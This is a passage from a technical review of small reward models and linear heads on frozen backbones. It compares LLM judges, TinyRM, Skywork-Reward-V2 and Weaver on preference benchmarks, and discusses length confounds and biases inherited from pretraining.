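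The accuracy of a linear head therefore partly measures the backbone. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) trains a linear classifier on the top-layer states of existing reward models and treats the classifier's accuracy as a measure of how well each model represents different kinds of preference.

With the backbone frozen, training the head is also an easy problem. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, show that a pairwise loss with a fixed penalty on large weights has exactly one best $w$, which in the simplest case satisfies

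$$w^* = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w^*\!\cdot d)\; d\,\big].$$

Here $\beta$ scales the score differences in the loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability that the head assigns to the wrong order. The best head is thus a weighted average of the differences $d$, with the most weight on the pairs where this probability is highest. Only the backbone and the choice of training pairs can change those differences.

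Li and colleagues used an optimiser that applies the penalty differently, so the formula is only a guide to the heads they trained, but their experiments fit it. They tried 540 combinations of training settings for one head. Every version ordered at least 99.5% of in-domain pairs correctly, and picking the best one changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 points.

A larger head does not make up for a weak backbone either. *OR Else* (2026) describes a non-linear head with about a million weights on a compressed copy of Llama-3.2-1B. After three training passes over 8,000 preference pairs, it ranked only 60% to 61% of those same pairs correctly. With over 100 weights per pair, the head was large enough to do better. The hidden states, noisy labels and brief training may all have limited its accuracy.

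Even training every weight has limited value on a weak backbone. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a linear reward model reached 66% accuracy on HH-RLHF, while a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 62%. GPT-2 was a weak baseline in Sun and colleagues' experiments too.

### Fifty judges and what their verdicts miss

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the verdicts of 50 prompted judges from 21 model families with heads trained on the same judges' internal states. Their hardest test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of response pairs in which the worse response looks better. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and averaging the two results cancelled any preference for the first or second position. The averaged verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. On easier pairs,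 the median judge was right 89% of the time.

Two kinds of head did much better, the lens head at 75.8% and the hidden-state head at 84.6%. The lens head applies the judge's own output layer to each layer's hidden state and uses the resulting verdicts, one number per layer, so for a 40-layer judge it has 40 weights and a bias. The hidden-state head compresses the hidden states to 48 numbers and has 49 trained weights, plus about a megabyte of stored values for the compression.

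However, the heads were trained on LLMBar labels, which were not used to produce the verdicts. The worse response in LLMBar is usually the longer one, so a rule that always prefers the shorter response scores 79.9%. The hidden-state head beats this rule by less than 5 points, and the lens head scores below it.

Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the part of the heads' inputs that could be predicted from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The hidden-state head still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a head scored 68.4% and the averaged verdicts scored 48.2%. So the judges' internal states contain information about quality that their verdicts don't reflect. The 68.6% is only a rough measure of how much, because the correction may remove real signs of quality that correlate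 with length, and it doesn't remove surface features outside the nine.

The next table extends the comparison to eight benchmarks and gives the average accuracy of the 50 judges in per cent. The length-only column shows how well a classifier does if it has labels but uses only response length. Mukherjee and Sitaram call this figure the surface-confound score.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens head | Hidden-state head |
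|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |
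| Average | 66 | 57.7 | 62.5 | 69.4 | 72.1 |

The lens head beats the single-order verdict by 11.7 points on average, but asking the judge in both orders provides 4.8 of those points without any labels. RewardBench 2 and LLMBar account for 80% of the hidden-state head's total gain over the two-order verdict. That head gains 0.3 points on JudgeBench and loses 2.7 on HH-RLHF.

The gain from the lens head follows the surface-confound score closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a head when the score is above about 75% and the two-order verdict otherwise. They also used scores from one run to predict the gains in another, with a correlation of 0.95. Both runs used the same eight benchmarks, so this shows the result is repeatable but not that the rule will hold on new benchmarks.

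The correlation could also be explained by length. A high score means that length helps predict the labels, and a trained head can learn this relationship that an untrained verdict doesn't use. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier beats both heads, and removing the nine surface features leaves the head only 8.6 points above its shuffled-label control.

Two further tests covered judges that rated one response at a time against a rubric, so there was no second response to compare for length. As Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted, the heads did no better than the judges' own ratings. But those ratings had almost no correlation with the human scores (−0.006 and +0.013), and each test had only 80 scored responses. Because both methods failed, these tests are weak support for the idea that heads help only where surface features mislead.

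A frozen model can score higher than this on HH-RLHF. Kirin's linear head reached 61.5% on pairs from the same dataset, with a backbone of only 2.6 billion parameters. That head used the hidden states of the replies, while Mukherjee and Sitaram used the state just before the judge gives its verdict. The result depends on the prompt, the token position and the number of labels as well as on the backbone.

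More accurate judges made better backbones, even after a head was added. The least accurate quarter of the judges rose from 50% to 65% accuracy with a head, which narrowed their gap to the most accurate quarter from 17 points to 8.

### Training the judge on the same labels

In *Opening LLM Judges*, the fairest test of freezing the backbone compares a head with a LoRA fine-tune, both trained on the same 256 human labels. It covers four judges and three benchmarks and reports accuracy in per cent.

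| Scorer | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 43.7 | 54.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 |
| Head on the frozen judge | 77.4 | 53.7 | 59.2 | 63.4 |
| LoRA fine-tune | 88.1 | 53.7 | 75.3 | 72.4 |

The head achieves about half of LoRA's average gain, and about three quarters of its gain on LLMBar. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the head makes the judge 7.5 points worse, while LoRA makes it 8.6 points better. Mukherjee and Sitaram describe the head as flat on that benchmark, which understates the loss. The 16-point gap shows that training the backbone can help even where length does not predict the label. Neither method helps on JudgeBench, perhaps because 256 labels are too few or because these judges cannot tell the responses apart.

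A larger experiment appears to favour freezing. It compared training all 23.6 billion weights of one judge, Mistral-Small-24B, with training a 41-weight lens head on the same 3,349 labels. Accuracy is in per cent, and the base figure for LLMBar is derived from the other rows.

| Test set | Pairs | Base judge | Full fine-tune | Lens head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 225 | 78.7 | 81.8 | 89.3 |
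| LLMBar | 47 | about 51 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| JudgeBench | 93 | 54.8 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 225 | 71.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| All | 590 | 70.0 | 65.9 | 75.3 |

The head's 9.4-point lead over the fine-tuned judge is too large to be chance. But the fine-tuned judge is also 4 points worse than the model it started from, so something probably went wrong in training. Mukherjee and Sitaram used their software's default settings without tuning them. They note that fine-tuning mainly taught the judge to answer in the required format, and they do not claim that a head beats a well-fine-tuned judge. LoRA's success with a thirteenth of the labels, although on a different set of judges, also suggests that the training setup was the problem. The experiment does show that freezing the backbone has a practical advantage, because a bad training run cannot damage it.

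Fitting the lens head takes far less compute than full fine-tuning, because the judge itself is not trained. Full fine-tuning needed three passes over the data on 16 high-end GPUs. The head takes up 164 bytes, compared with 94 gigabytes for the fine-tuned judge. Scoring takes the same compute with either method, because both run the whole judge twice per pair, once for each order. Mukherjee and Sitaram give no running times.

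### The same recipe from 2 to 32 billion parameters

Li and colleagues varied the size of the backbone instead. They used Qwen3-VL, a family of models for text and images, and trained linear heads on web captions. In each training pair, the chosen response was the original caption and the rejected one was an altered copy, such as "a blue fence" in place of "a red fence". The pairs therefore needed no human labelling, although Li and colleagues used one human-labelled benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, to choose the layer. The head on the 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 weights.

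The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. The figures for Multimodal RewardBench are unweighted averages over five categories: correctness, general preference, knowledge, mathematics and coding. The last column shows how often a frozen model gives the better response a higher probability.

| Backbone | Layers below the top | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | Frozen model's own probability, VL-RewardBench |
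|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 | 60.2 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| 4 billion | 6 | 63.5 | 68.0 | 52.5 |
| 8 billion | 12 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 54.2 |
| 32 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 72.4 | not given |

Increasing the backbone from 2 to 32 billion parameters adds about 6 points on each benchmark, with an almost identical head. Nearly all of the improvement on Multimodal RewardBench comes by 8 billion parameters, while most of the improvement on VL-RewardBench comes beyond that size. The comparison is not quite even, because the 4- and 32-billion-parameter models had a quarter as many training pairs as the other two. At 2 billion parameters, training on the smaller set lowered the Multimodal RewardBench average by 1.8 points but raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 1 point.

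The head on the 32-billion-parameter backbone beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, but it does not use all of the backbone's ability to judge responses. On a third benchmark, MMRB2, the same frozen model averaged 64.6% as a prompted judge and 59.9% with the head, the reverse of the LLMBar result. One likely reason is that altered captions teach the head only some of what people care about in a response.

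Li and colleagues tested freezing most directly with the 2-billion-parameter model and 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a collection of image descriptions and answers ranked by AI feedback. They trained a head on these pairs, then trained the language model as well. The VL-RewardBench column excludes 326 test pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | Trained weights | In-domain | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, no overlap |
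|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | head only | 55.1 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | head and language model | 63.7 | 61.3 | 72.7 |
| Captions with one altered detail | head only | 82.0 | 57.4 | 74.7 |

Training the backbone adds 8.6 points in-domain, 6.9 on Multimodal RewardBench and 5.5 on VL-RewardBench, even though the fully trained model processed only half as many pairs. Better training pairs recover part of this gain. A head trained on altered captions beats the fully trained model by 2 points on VL-RewardBench, a difference within the noise for 921 pairs, but it is still about 4 points behind on Multimodal RewardBench.

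There is less evidence at larger sizes. Full fine-tuning, apparently on the altered captions, matched the head on Multimodal RewardBench only at 8 billion parameters and above. It trailed the head on VL-RewardBench at 32 billion, but Li and colleagues stopped that run after 150 of 400 steps. They estimate that training a head takes about a thousandth of the compute of full fine-tuning, excluding the compute needed to run the backbone over the training pairs, which both methods require.

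### Why the last layer can mislead

The choice of layer mattered almost as much as training the backbone. On the 4-billion-parameter model, moving the head from the last layer to six layers below it raised the Multimodal RewardBench average by 5.8 points. The last layer of a language model serves to predict the next token, so information about the quality of a whole response may be easier to extract from earlier layers.

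Mukherjee and Sitaram found something similar by editing a judge's hidden states while it ran. They replaced the state at one layer with the state from the same pair in the opposite order and checked whether the verdict changed. For the typical judge, the replacement began to change the verdict 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict became readable with the judge's own output layer only at 91%.

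Training a reward model seems to move the signal closer to the output. *reward-lens* (2026) tracks the score of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer and finds that the model's preference forms about 90% of the way through its layers for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. This makes sense because training fits the last layer to the head on top of it. However, Mukherjee and Sitaram report that a middle layer of trained reward models agrees better with human labels than the final score does. The findings are compatible because the final score can form late and still lose information available in earlier layers.

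A test that puts the head on the last layer of a frozen backbone will exaggerate the benefit of training the backbone. Part of that benefit would come from bringing up information from lower layers, which a head can read directly without that training.

### When freezing protects accuracy on new data

Fine-tuning a whole model is usually more accurate than training only a linear head when the test data resemble the training data, but it can be less accurate when they differ. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods for image models on ten datasets. Full fine-tuning had higher in-domain accuracy than linear heads (85% versus 83%) but lower out-of-domain accuracy (59% versus 66%).

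They explain the loss with a model small enough to analyse exactly. It computes $f(x) = v\cdot Bx$, where $B$ turns an input into features and $v$ is a linear head. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct outputs, fine-tuning changes $B$ along the gradient of the squared error,

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so $\nabla_B L\,u = 0$. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the features along $u$ unchanged but changes the head that uses them.

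Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and pretraining has found the right feature at half the right scale, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The head starts at 0.5, and $x_2$ is zero in all the training data. If the feature is frozen, training raises the head to 2 and the model is correct everywhere. If both are trainable, the head and the coefficient of $x_1$ rise together until each equals 1. The model then computes $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but gives half the correct output when $x_1$ is zero.

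Training the head first and then the whole model avoids this. In the example, the error is already zero when the feature becomes trainable, so further training changes nothing. On the ten image datasets, this two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point in-domain and 10 points out-of-domain.

Freezing protects accuracy only when the pretrained features are good and the new data differs a lot from the training data. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning could beat freezing out-of-domain too when the pretrained model was weaker or the test data was close to the training data. This may explain why training the backbone helped on both benchmarks in the RLAIF-V experiment. A 2-billion-parameter model's features may not be good enough, or the benchmarks may not differ enough from RLAIF-V.

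The theory also assumes that one head can suit both the old data and the new, which is often untrue of preference labels. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a head on LLMBar and tested it on RewardBench 2, it was 29 points worse than the judge's own verdict, although the backbone had not changed. Freezing the backbone preserves its features, but the head can still learn a rule that holds on only one benchmark. For example, a head that has learned to prefer short responses will fail wherever the better response is longer.

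### Biases from pretraining

Freezing preserves some features that developers may not want. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open models. They asked 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each reward model scored one-word answers. They then used a dictionary validated by psychologists to identify agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "freedom" and "success"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family").

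Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Among the ten best-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The ordering reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Christian and colleagues describe the effect as medium-sized.

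The same difference exists in the models before any preference training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that two language models give to an answer $y$ to a question $x$. The logarithm of the ratio,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y\mid x)},$$

acts as a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. To keep very unlikely words from dominating, they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, so a larger backbone doesn't remove the bias.

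To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues used LoRA to train their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With a second dataset, the gap became small after roughly 100,000 pairs. A third reward model, built on Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the others.

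None of these experiments kept the backbone fully frozen. A head on a frozen backbone is less able to correct an inherited bias. It could learn to ignore a direction linked to agency or communion, but only if using that direction made it worse at predicting the labels. Preference pairs seldom depend on whether freedom is better than love, and where the labels provide no evidence, the backbone determines which one the head scores higher.

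Li and colleagues' heads show this happening with a simpler feature, response length. They trained the heads for the 2- and 8-billion-parameter models on the same kind of altered captions, two thirds of which were exactly as long as the originals. Scores from the smaller model's head correlated at −0.57 with response length, and scores from the larger model's head at +0.44. In the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, where length largely determines the result, the smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%.

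## Reward models that are small in total

The scorers in the earlier sections are small only if the backbone isn't counted. A stricter test requires the whole scorer to be small, including the backbone.

A small head's success depends largely on its backbone, so that success shows little about how large a model has to be to judge an answer. When a 400-million-parameter model judges answers well from the text alone, judging that kind of answer doesn't take billions of parameters.

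A head on the policy still adds less computation than a small separate reward model. One pass through a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 400-million-parameter reward model needs about 1,500 times as much computation per token as a head of SWIFT's size, but a twentieth as much as a second 8-billion-parameter model.

### TinyRM: one small model per domain

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) built the TinyRM scorers from ModernBERT, a masked language model with 150 or 400 million parameters. This kind of model learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, whereas the models in earlier sections process text from left to right.

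Pan first tried adding a classification head to ModernBERT, then labelling individual tokens, but neither worked well. A fill-in-the-blank format did much better. The prompt contains an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", two responses numbered 0 and 1, and a final sentence that says which is better, with the number left blank. The model learns to predict the missing number.

Pan also limited how much training could change the model, by freezing its lower layers. The best 400-million-parameter chat model kept 26 of its 28 layers frozen. The reasoning models used DoRA as well, a variant of LoRA that separates the size of each weight vector from its direction:

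$$W' = m\,\frac{W_0 + BA}{\lVert W_0 + BA\rVert}.$$

Here $W_0$ is the pretrained matrix, $B$ and $A$ are small trained matrices, $m$ holds the trained magnitudes, and the division is column by column. Pan reports that DoRA clearly helped with reasoning, but leaves separate tests of each method to future work.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent, with its two chat categories merged.

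| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, three specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, three specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for everything | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant reward model | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

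Pan claims that TinyRM rivals models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety. Its larger specialist models match the 70-billion-parameter model on reasoning and come within 3.5 points on safety. On chat, they trail it by 11 points and also score below an older reward model of their own size. Extra training on conversations raised the chat score to 83.9%, still about 6 points below the 70-billion-parameter model.

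The claim fails for a general-purpose reward model. A 400-million-parameter model trained on all the data scored 15 points below the large model and even below the 150-million-parameter specialists. Averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good generalist either. A user therefore has to know a prompt's domain before scoring the responses.

The comparison also isn't like for like, as Pan acknowledges, because TinyRM takes both responses as input at once, while RewardBench normally has a model score each one separately. A scorer that takes both can favour one position, as Kirin's evaluator did, and Pan gives no results with the order reversed. The format is also awkward for best-of-N selection, because finding the best of 64 responses takes 63 comparisons in a knockout, or 2,016 if every pair is compared.

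The reasoning score may partly reflect the benchmark. The OpenAssistant model scores 38.5%, well below chance, so some feature it rewards must be more common in the wrong answers. A specialist trained on 54,600 reasoning pairs could learn to penalise such a feature without checking the mathematics or code.

### How RewardBench hides differences in size

Good reward models get similar scores on RewardBench. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model at 93.1% and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron at 92.2%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, a revised version of the Skywork model gets 64.7% and Nemotron gets 69.5%.

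Those RM-Bench figures come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which also compared 31 open reward models across benchmarks. Improvements on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably come with improvements on other benchmarks. Of the 20 models with the highest RewardBench scores, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

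*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Five of its six domains are factuality, precise instructions (such as avoiding a certain letter), mathematics, safety and focus (staying on topic), and in these the scorer has to pick the one right answer out of four. The sixth, ties, has questions with several right answers, and the scorer must rank every right answer above every wrong one and give the right ones similar scores.

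The four-way format itself widens accuracy gaps between scorers. If a scorer prefers the right answer to any one wrong answer with probability $p$, and the three comparisons are independent, it picks the right answer with probability $p^3$. That is 73% for $p = 0.90$ and 86% for $p = 0.95$, so a 5-point gap in pairwise accuracy becomes a 13-point gap in selection accuracy. Real comparisons are not independent, because all three involve the same right answer, but the calculation shows why small differences in pairwise accuracy can matter in selection.

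Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and its accuracy in choosing among 16 responses. The score predicted results in reinforcement learning much less well.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are conventional reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Liu and colleagues trained every size on the same 26 million preference pairs, which avoids differences in training data, one of the main problems in comparing models from different developers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with three older reward models at the bottom. "Hard style" is the part of RM-Bench where the worse response has the more attractive style, and "human votes" is the preference test from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

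| Backbone | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Hard style | Human votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 90.3 | 68.3 | 59.7 | 67.6 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 93.4 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 89.9 | 64.3 | 57.8 | 66.6 | 72.3 |
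| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 93.0 | 74.7 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 77.3 | 85.8 |
| First Skywork, 8 billion | 93.1 | 71.8 | 49.3 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| First Skywork, 27 billion | 94.3 | 75.3 | 42.1 | 63.6 | 71.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 95.1 | 76.5 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 73.8 |

Scaling Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters adds 8.5 points on RewardBench and 16.9 on RewardBench 2. Much of the extra gain may come from RewardBench 2's four-way format, since cubing the two models' RewardBench scores gives 62% and 82%, close to their actual RewardBench 2 results.

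The effect of size varies by domain. Between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, accuracy rises from 34.0% to 72.9% on ties and from 58.2% to 79.8% on factuality. These two domains account for 60% of the total difference. Smaller models probably store fewer facts, which would explain the factuality result. On mathematics, the gain is only 5.4 points, and the smallest model scores 71.6%, against 69.9% for the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. With 183 questions, that lead could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the smallest model is much worse.

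Liu and colleagues report that their 1.7-billion-parameter model beats a 70-billion-parameter one on five of seven benchmarks. It loses on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, by 4.8 and 8.2 points. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model has a higher average score than the first 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, but trails it by 10.5 points on RewardBench 2.

The choice of backbone can matter as much as its size. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama model averages 6.5 points more than the Qwen3 model. Qwen3's average rises by less than that between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

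Above 8 billion parameters, the gains look smaller. *AdaJudge* (2026) notes that the first 8- and 27-billion-parameter Skywork models had the same training data and objective, though their backbones come from different families. The larger model scores 3.5 points higher on RewardBench 2 and 67.7% versus 66.5% on a benchmark from *Probing Preference Representations*, but 7 points lower on hard style.

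Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.1, which scored 72.8% on RewardBench 2 at 8 billion parameters and 76.1% at 70 billion. By Miller's formula, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so the difference is probably real, but it is modest for nearly nine times the parameters. The larger model scored 7 points higher on factuality and 4 points lower on focus.

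*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a newer test based on individual users' preferences, gives similar results. The 1-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model averages 66.9% over three subject areas. Three older InternLM2 reward models score 54.4% at 1.8 billion parameters, 70.9% at 7 billion and 65.9% at 20 billion.

### How much the preference data contribute

The same small backbones judge very poorly without reward training. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, prompted 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters to judge responses in four domains of RewardBench 2 (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics and focus). The best of three prompting formats averaged 21.0% accuracy, below the 25% expected from guessing.

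| Backbone | Prompted, best format | Skywork-Reward-V2 training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 16.2 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 32.2 | 75.6 |

On these four domains, training adds more than 40 points at either size, while the larger backbone adds 13 after training. Comparison with the prompted scores somewhat exaggerates the benefit of training, because a model that does worse than guessing may be failing to give a usable verdict, and its score is then a poor measure of how well it can tell answers apart.

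Wang and colleagues' method needs no preference labels. A small model guesses the instruction from the response, and the score is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. This raises the average over the 13 models to 34.5%. About 60% of the gain comes from the focus domain, where wrong answers are off topic. The other three domains improve by 5 to 8 points but only reach between 23% and 28%, close to chance, so the method cannot replace preference data for judging correctness.

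Liu and colleagues selected their 26 million pairs from 40 million, which came from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, people labelled a small set with help from search engines and language models. Several large language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The reward model's mistakes determined which pairs to label next. If the model gave the correct order of a pair a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the system retrieved 8 similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a pair with $p = 0.7$ led to 3 more. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and the second stage filtered the rest automatically.

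Training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs from an early version of the dataset did not improve the reward model. By contrast, 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The experiment does not show how few pairs a 0.6-billion-parameter model would need.

Human work was the most important part of the curation. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, using the full protocol for annotators raised the score by 3.2 points, slightly more than the difference between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

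### Weaver: a small scorer with 33 teachers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines the scores of 33 reward models and prompted judges, most with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. A small model then learns to imitate the combined score.

Weaver turns each verifier's score into a vote $s_i$ for or against an answer. If the verifiers err independently, the odds that the answer is correct ($Y=1$) are

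$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid s)}{P(Y=0\mid s)}=\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}\prod_i \frac{P(s_i\mid Y=1)}{P(s_i\mid Y=0)}.$$

If a verifier approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, its approval doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If it approves 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies those odds by nine. Weaver estimates these approval rates from how often pairs of verifiers agree. It needs correctness labels for only 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often answers are right.

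The small scorer is ModernBERT-Large, the backbone of the larger TinyRM models, with one linear layer on top. It takes a question and one response and learns to predict Weaver's probability. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that are correct, with the small scorer trained on different shares of each benchmark. MMLU College and MMLU Pro contain exam questions from many subjects.

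| Method | MATH | GPQA | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Small scorer, 5% for training | 78.4 | 42.6 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| Small scorer, 20% for training | 83.9 | 52.7 | 87.6 | 76.8 | 75.3 |
| Small scorer, 80% for training | 91.4 | 71.8 | 93.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
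| Full Weaver | 93.4 | 73.2 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.9 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues give the small scorer's share of Weaver's accuracy as 98.7% in one passage and 98.2% in another. The figure from the four benchmarks above is 97.8%. These percentages overstate how much of Weaver's benefit the small scorer keeps, because a single unselected response already has 78% of Weaver's accuracy. The small scorer keeps about 90% of Weaver's improvement over a single response.

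It also needs a lot of training data from the same benchmark. With 5% of the data, it selects responses no better than taking the first one, and it beats majority voting only once it has somewhere between 10% and 20%.

The steep rise on GPQA, from 42.6% to 71.8%, could reflect a leak between the training and test data. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and tested on 20%, but their account of the distillation does not specify whether they divided questions or responses. If responses to the same question appeared in both sets, the scorer could have learned which final answer Weaver scored highest for that question, a leak similar to the one in Kirin's first version. If they divided questions, the MATH result is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3 points.

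The reported 99.97% reduction in computation applies to verification alone. Total computation, including writing the 100 responses, falls from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs per question (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations), a reduction of 97%. Scoring with the small model adds only 0.57% to the computation used to write the responses.

### What each small model trades for its size

TinyRM keeps its models small by limiting each one to a single domain. The reasoning specialist needed only 54,600 training pairs and the safety specialist about 42,000, so this approach takes the fewest resources when the task is known in advance. The chat specialist was the weakest of the three, even though it had about 182,000 pairs, most of them from the noisy HH-RLHF data.

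Skywork-Reward-V2 uses more curated data to make up for its models' small size, and the models still handle a broad range of tasks. Curating the data takes a lot of work but only has to be done once, after which the models can score any policy's text without new labels. Large language models supplied many of the original labels, so the small models depend on larger ones, but only during training.

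Weaver's small scorer needs large verifiers to teach it each new task. With an 80:20 split, all 33 verifiers have to score 80% of the responses before the small model can score the rest, so distillation avoids at most 20% of their work within the experiment. To approach the advertised saving, the small model would have to score many more responses of the same kind than the verifiers did.

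## Tests on new data and against simple rules

A head can do well on held-out data without measuring correctness, because right and wrong answers differ in other ways. Wrong answers may be longer or come mostly from hard questions, and the head will learn either pattern. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 test heads on new kinds of data, compare them with rules that use no hidden states, or do both. The heads often beat these rules only slightly, and some do worse than the rules on new data.

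### A length cue in two datasets

Suppose a dataset has 500 correct and 500 wrong responses. Of the correct ones, 450 are shorter than 200 words, and of the wrong ones, 100 are. A rule that calls every short response correct is right about 450 correct responses and 400 wrong ones, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{450+400}{1000} = 85\%.$$

The questions in a second dataset are harder, so correct answers need more working, and the policy often stops early when it can't find a solution. Of the 500 correct responses, 150 are short, compared with 300 of the 500 wrong ones. The same rule is right about the 150 short correct responses and the 200 long wrong ones, which is 350 of 1,000, or 35%. This is worse than guessing.

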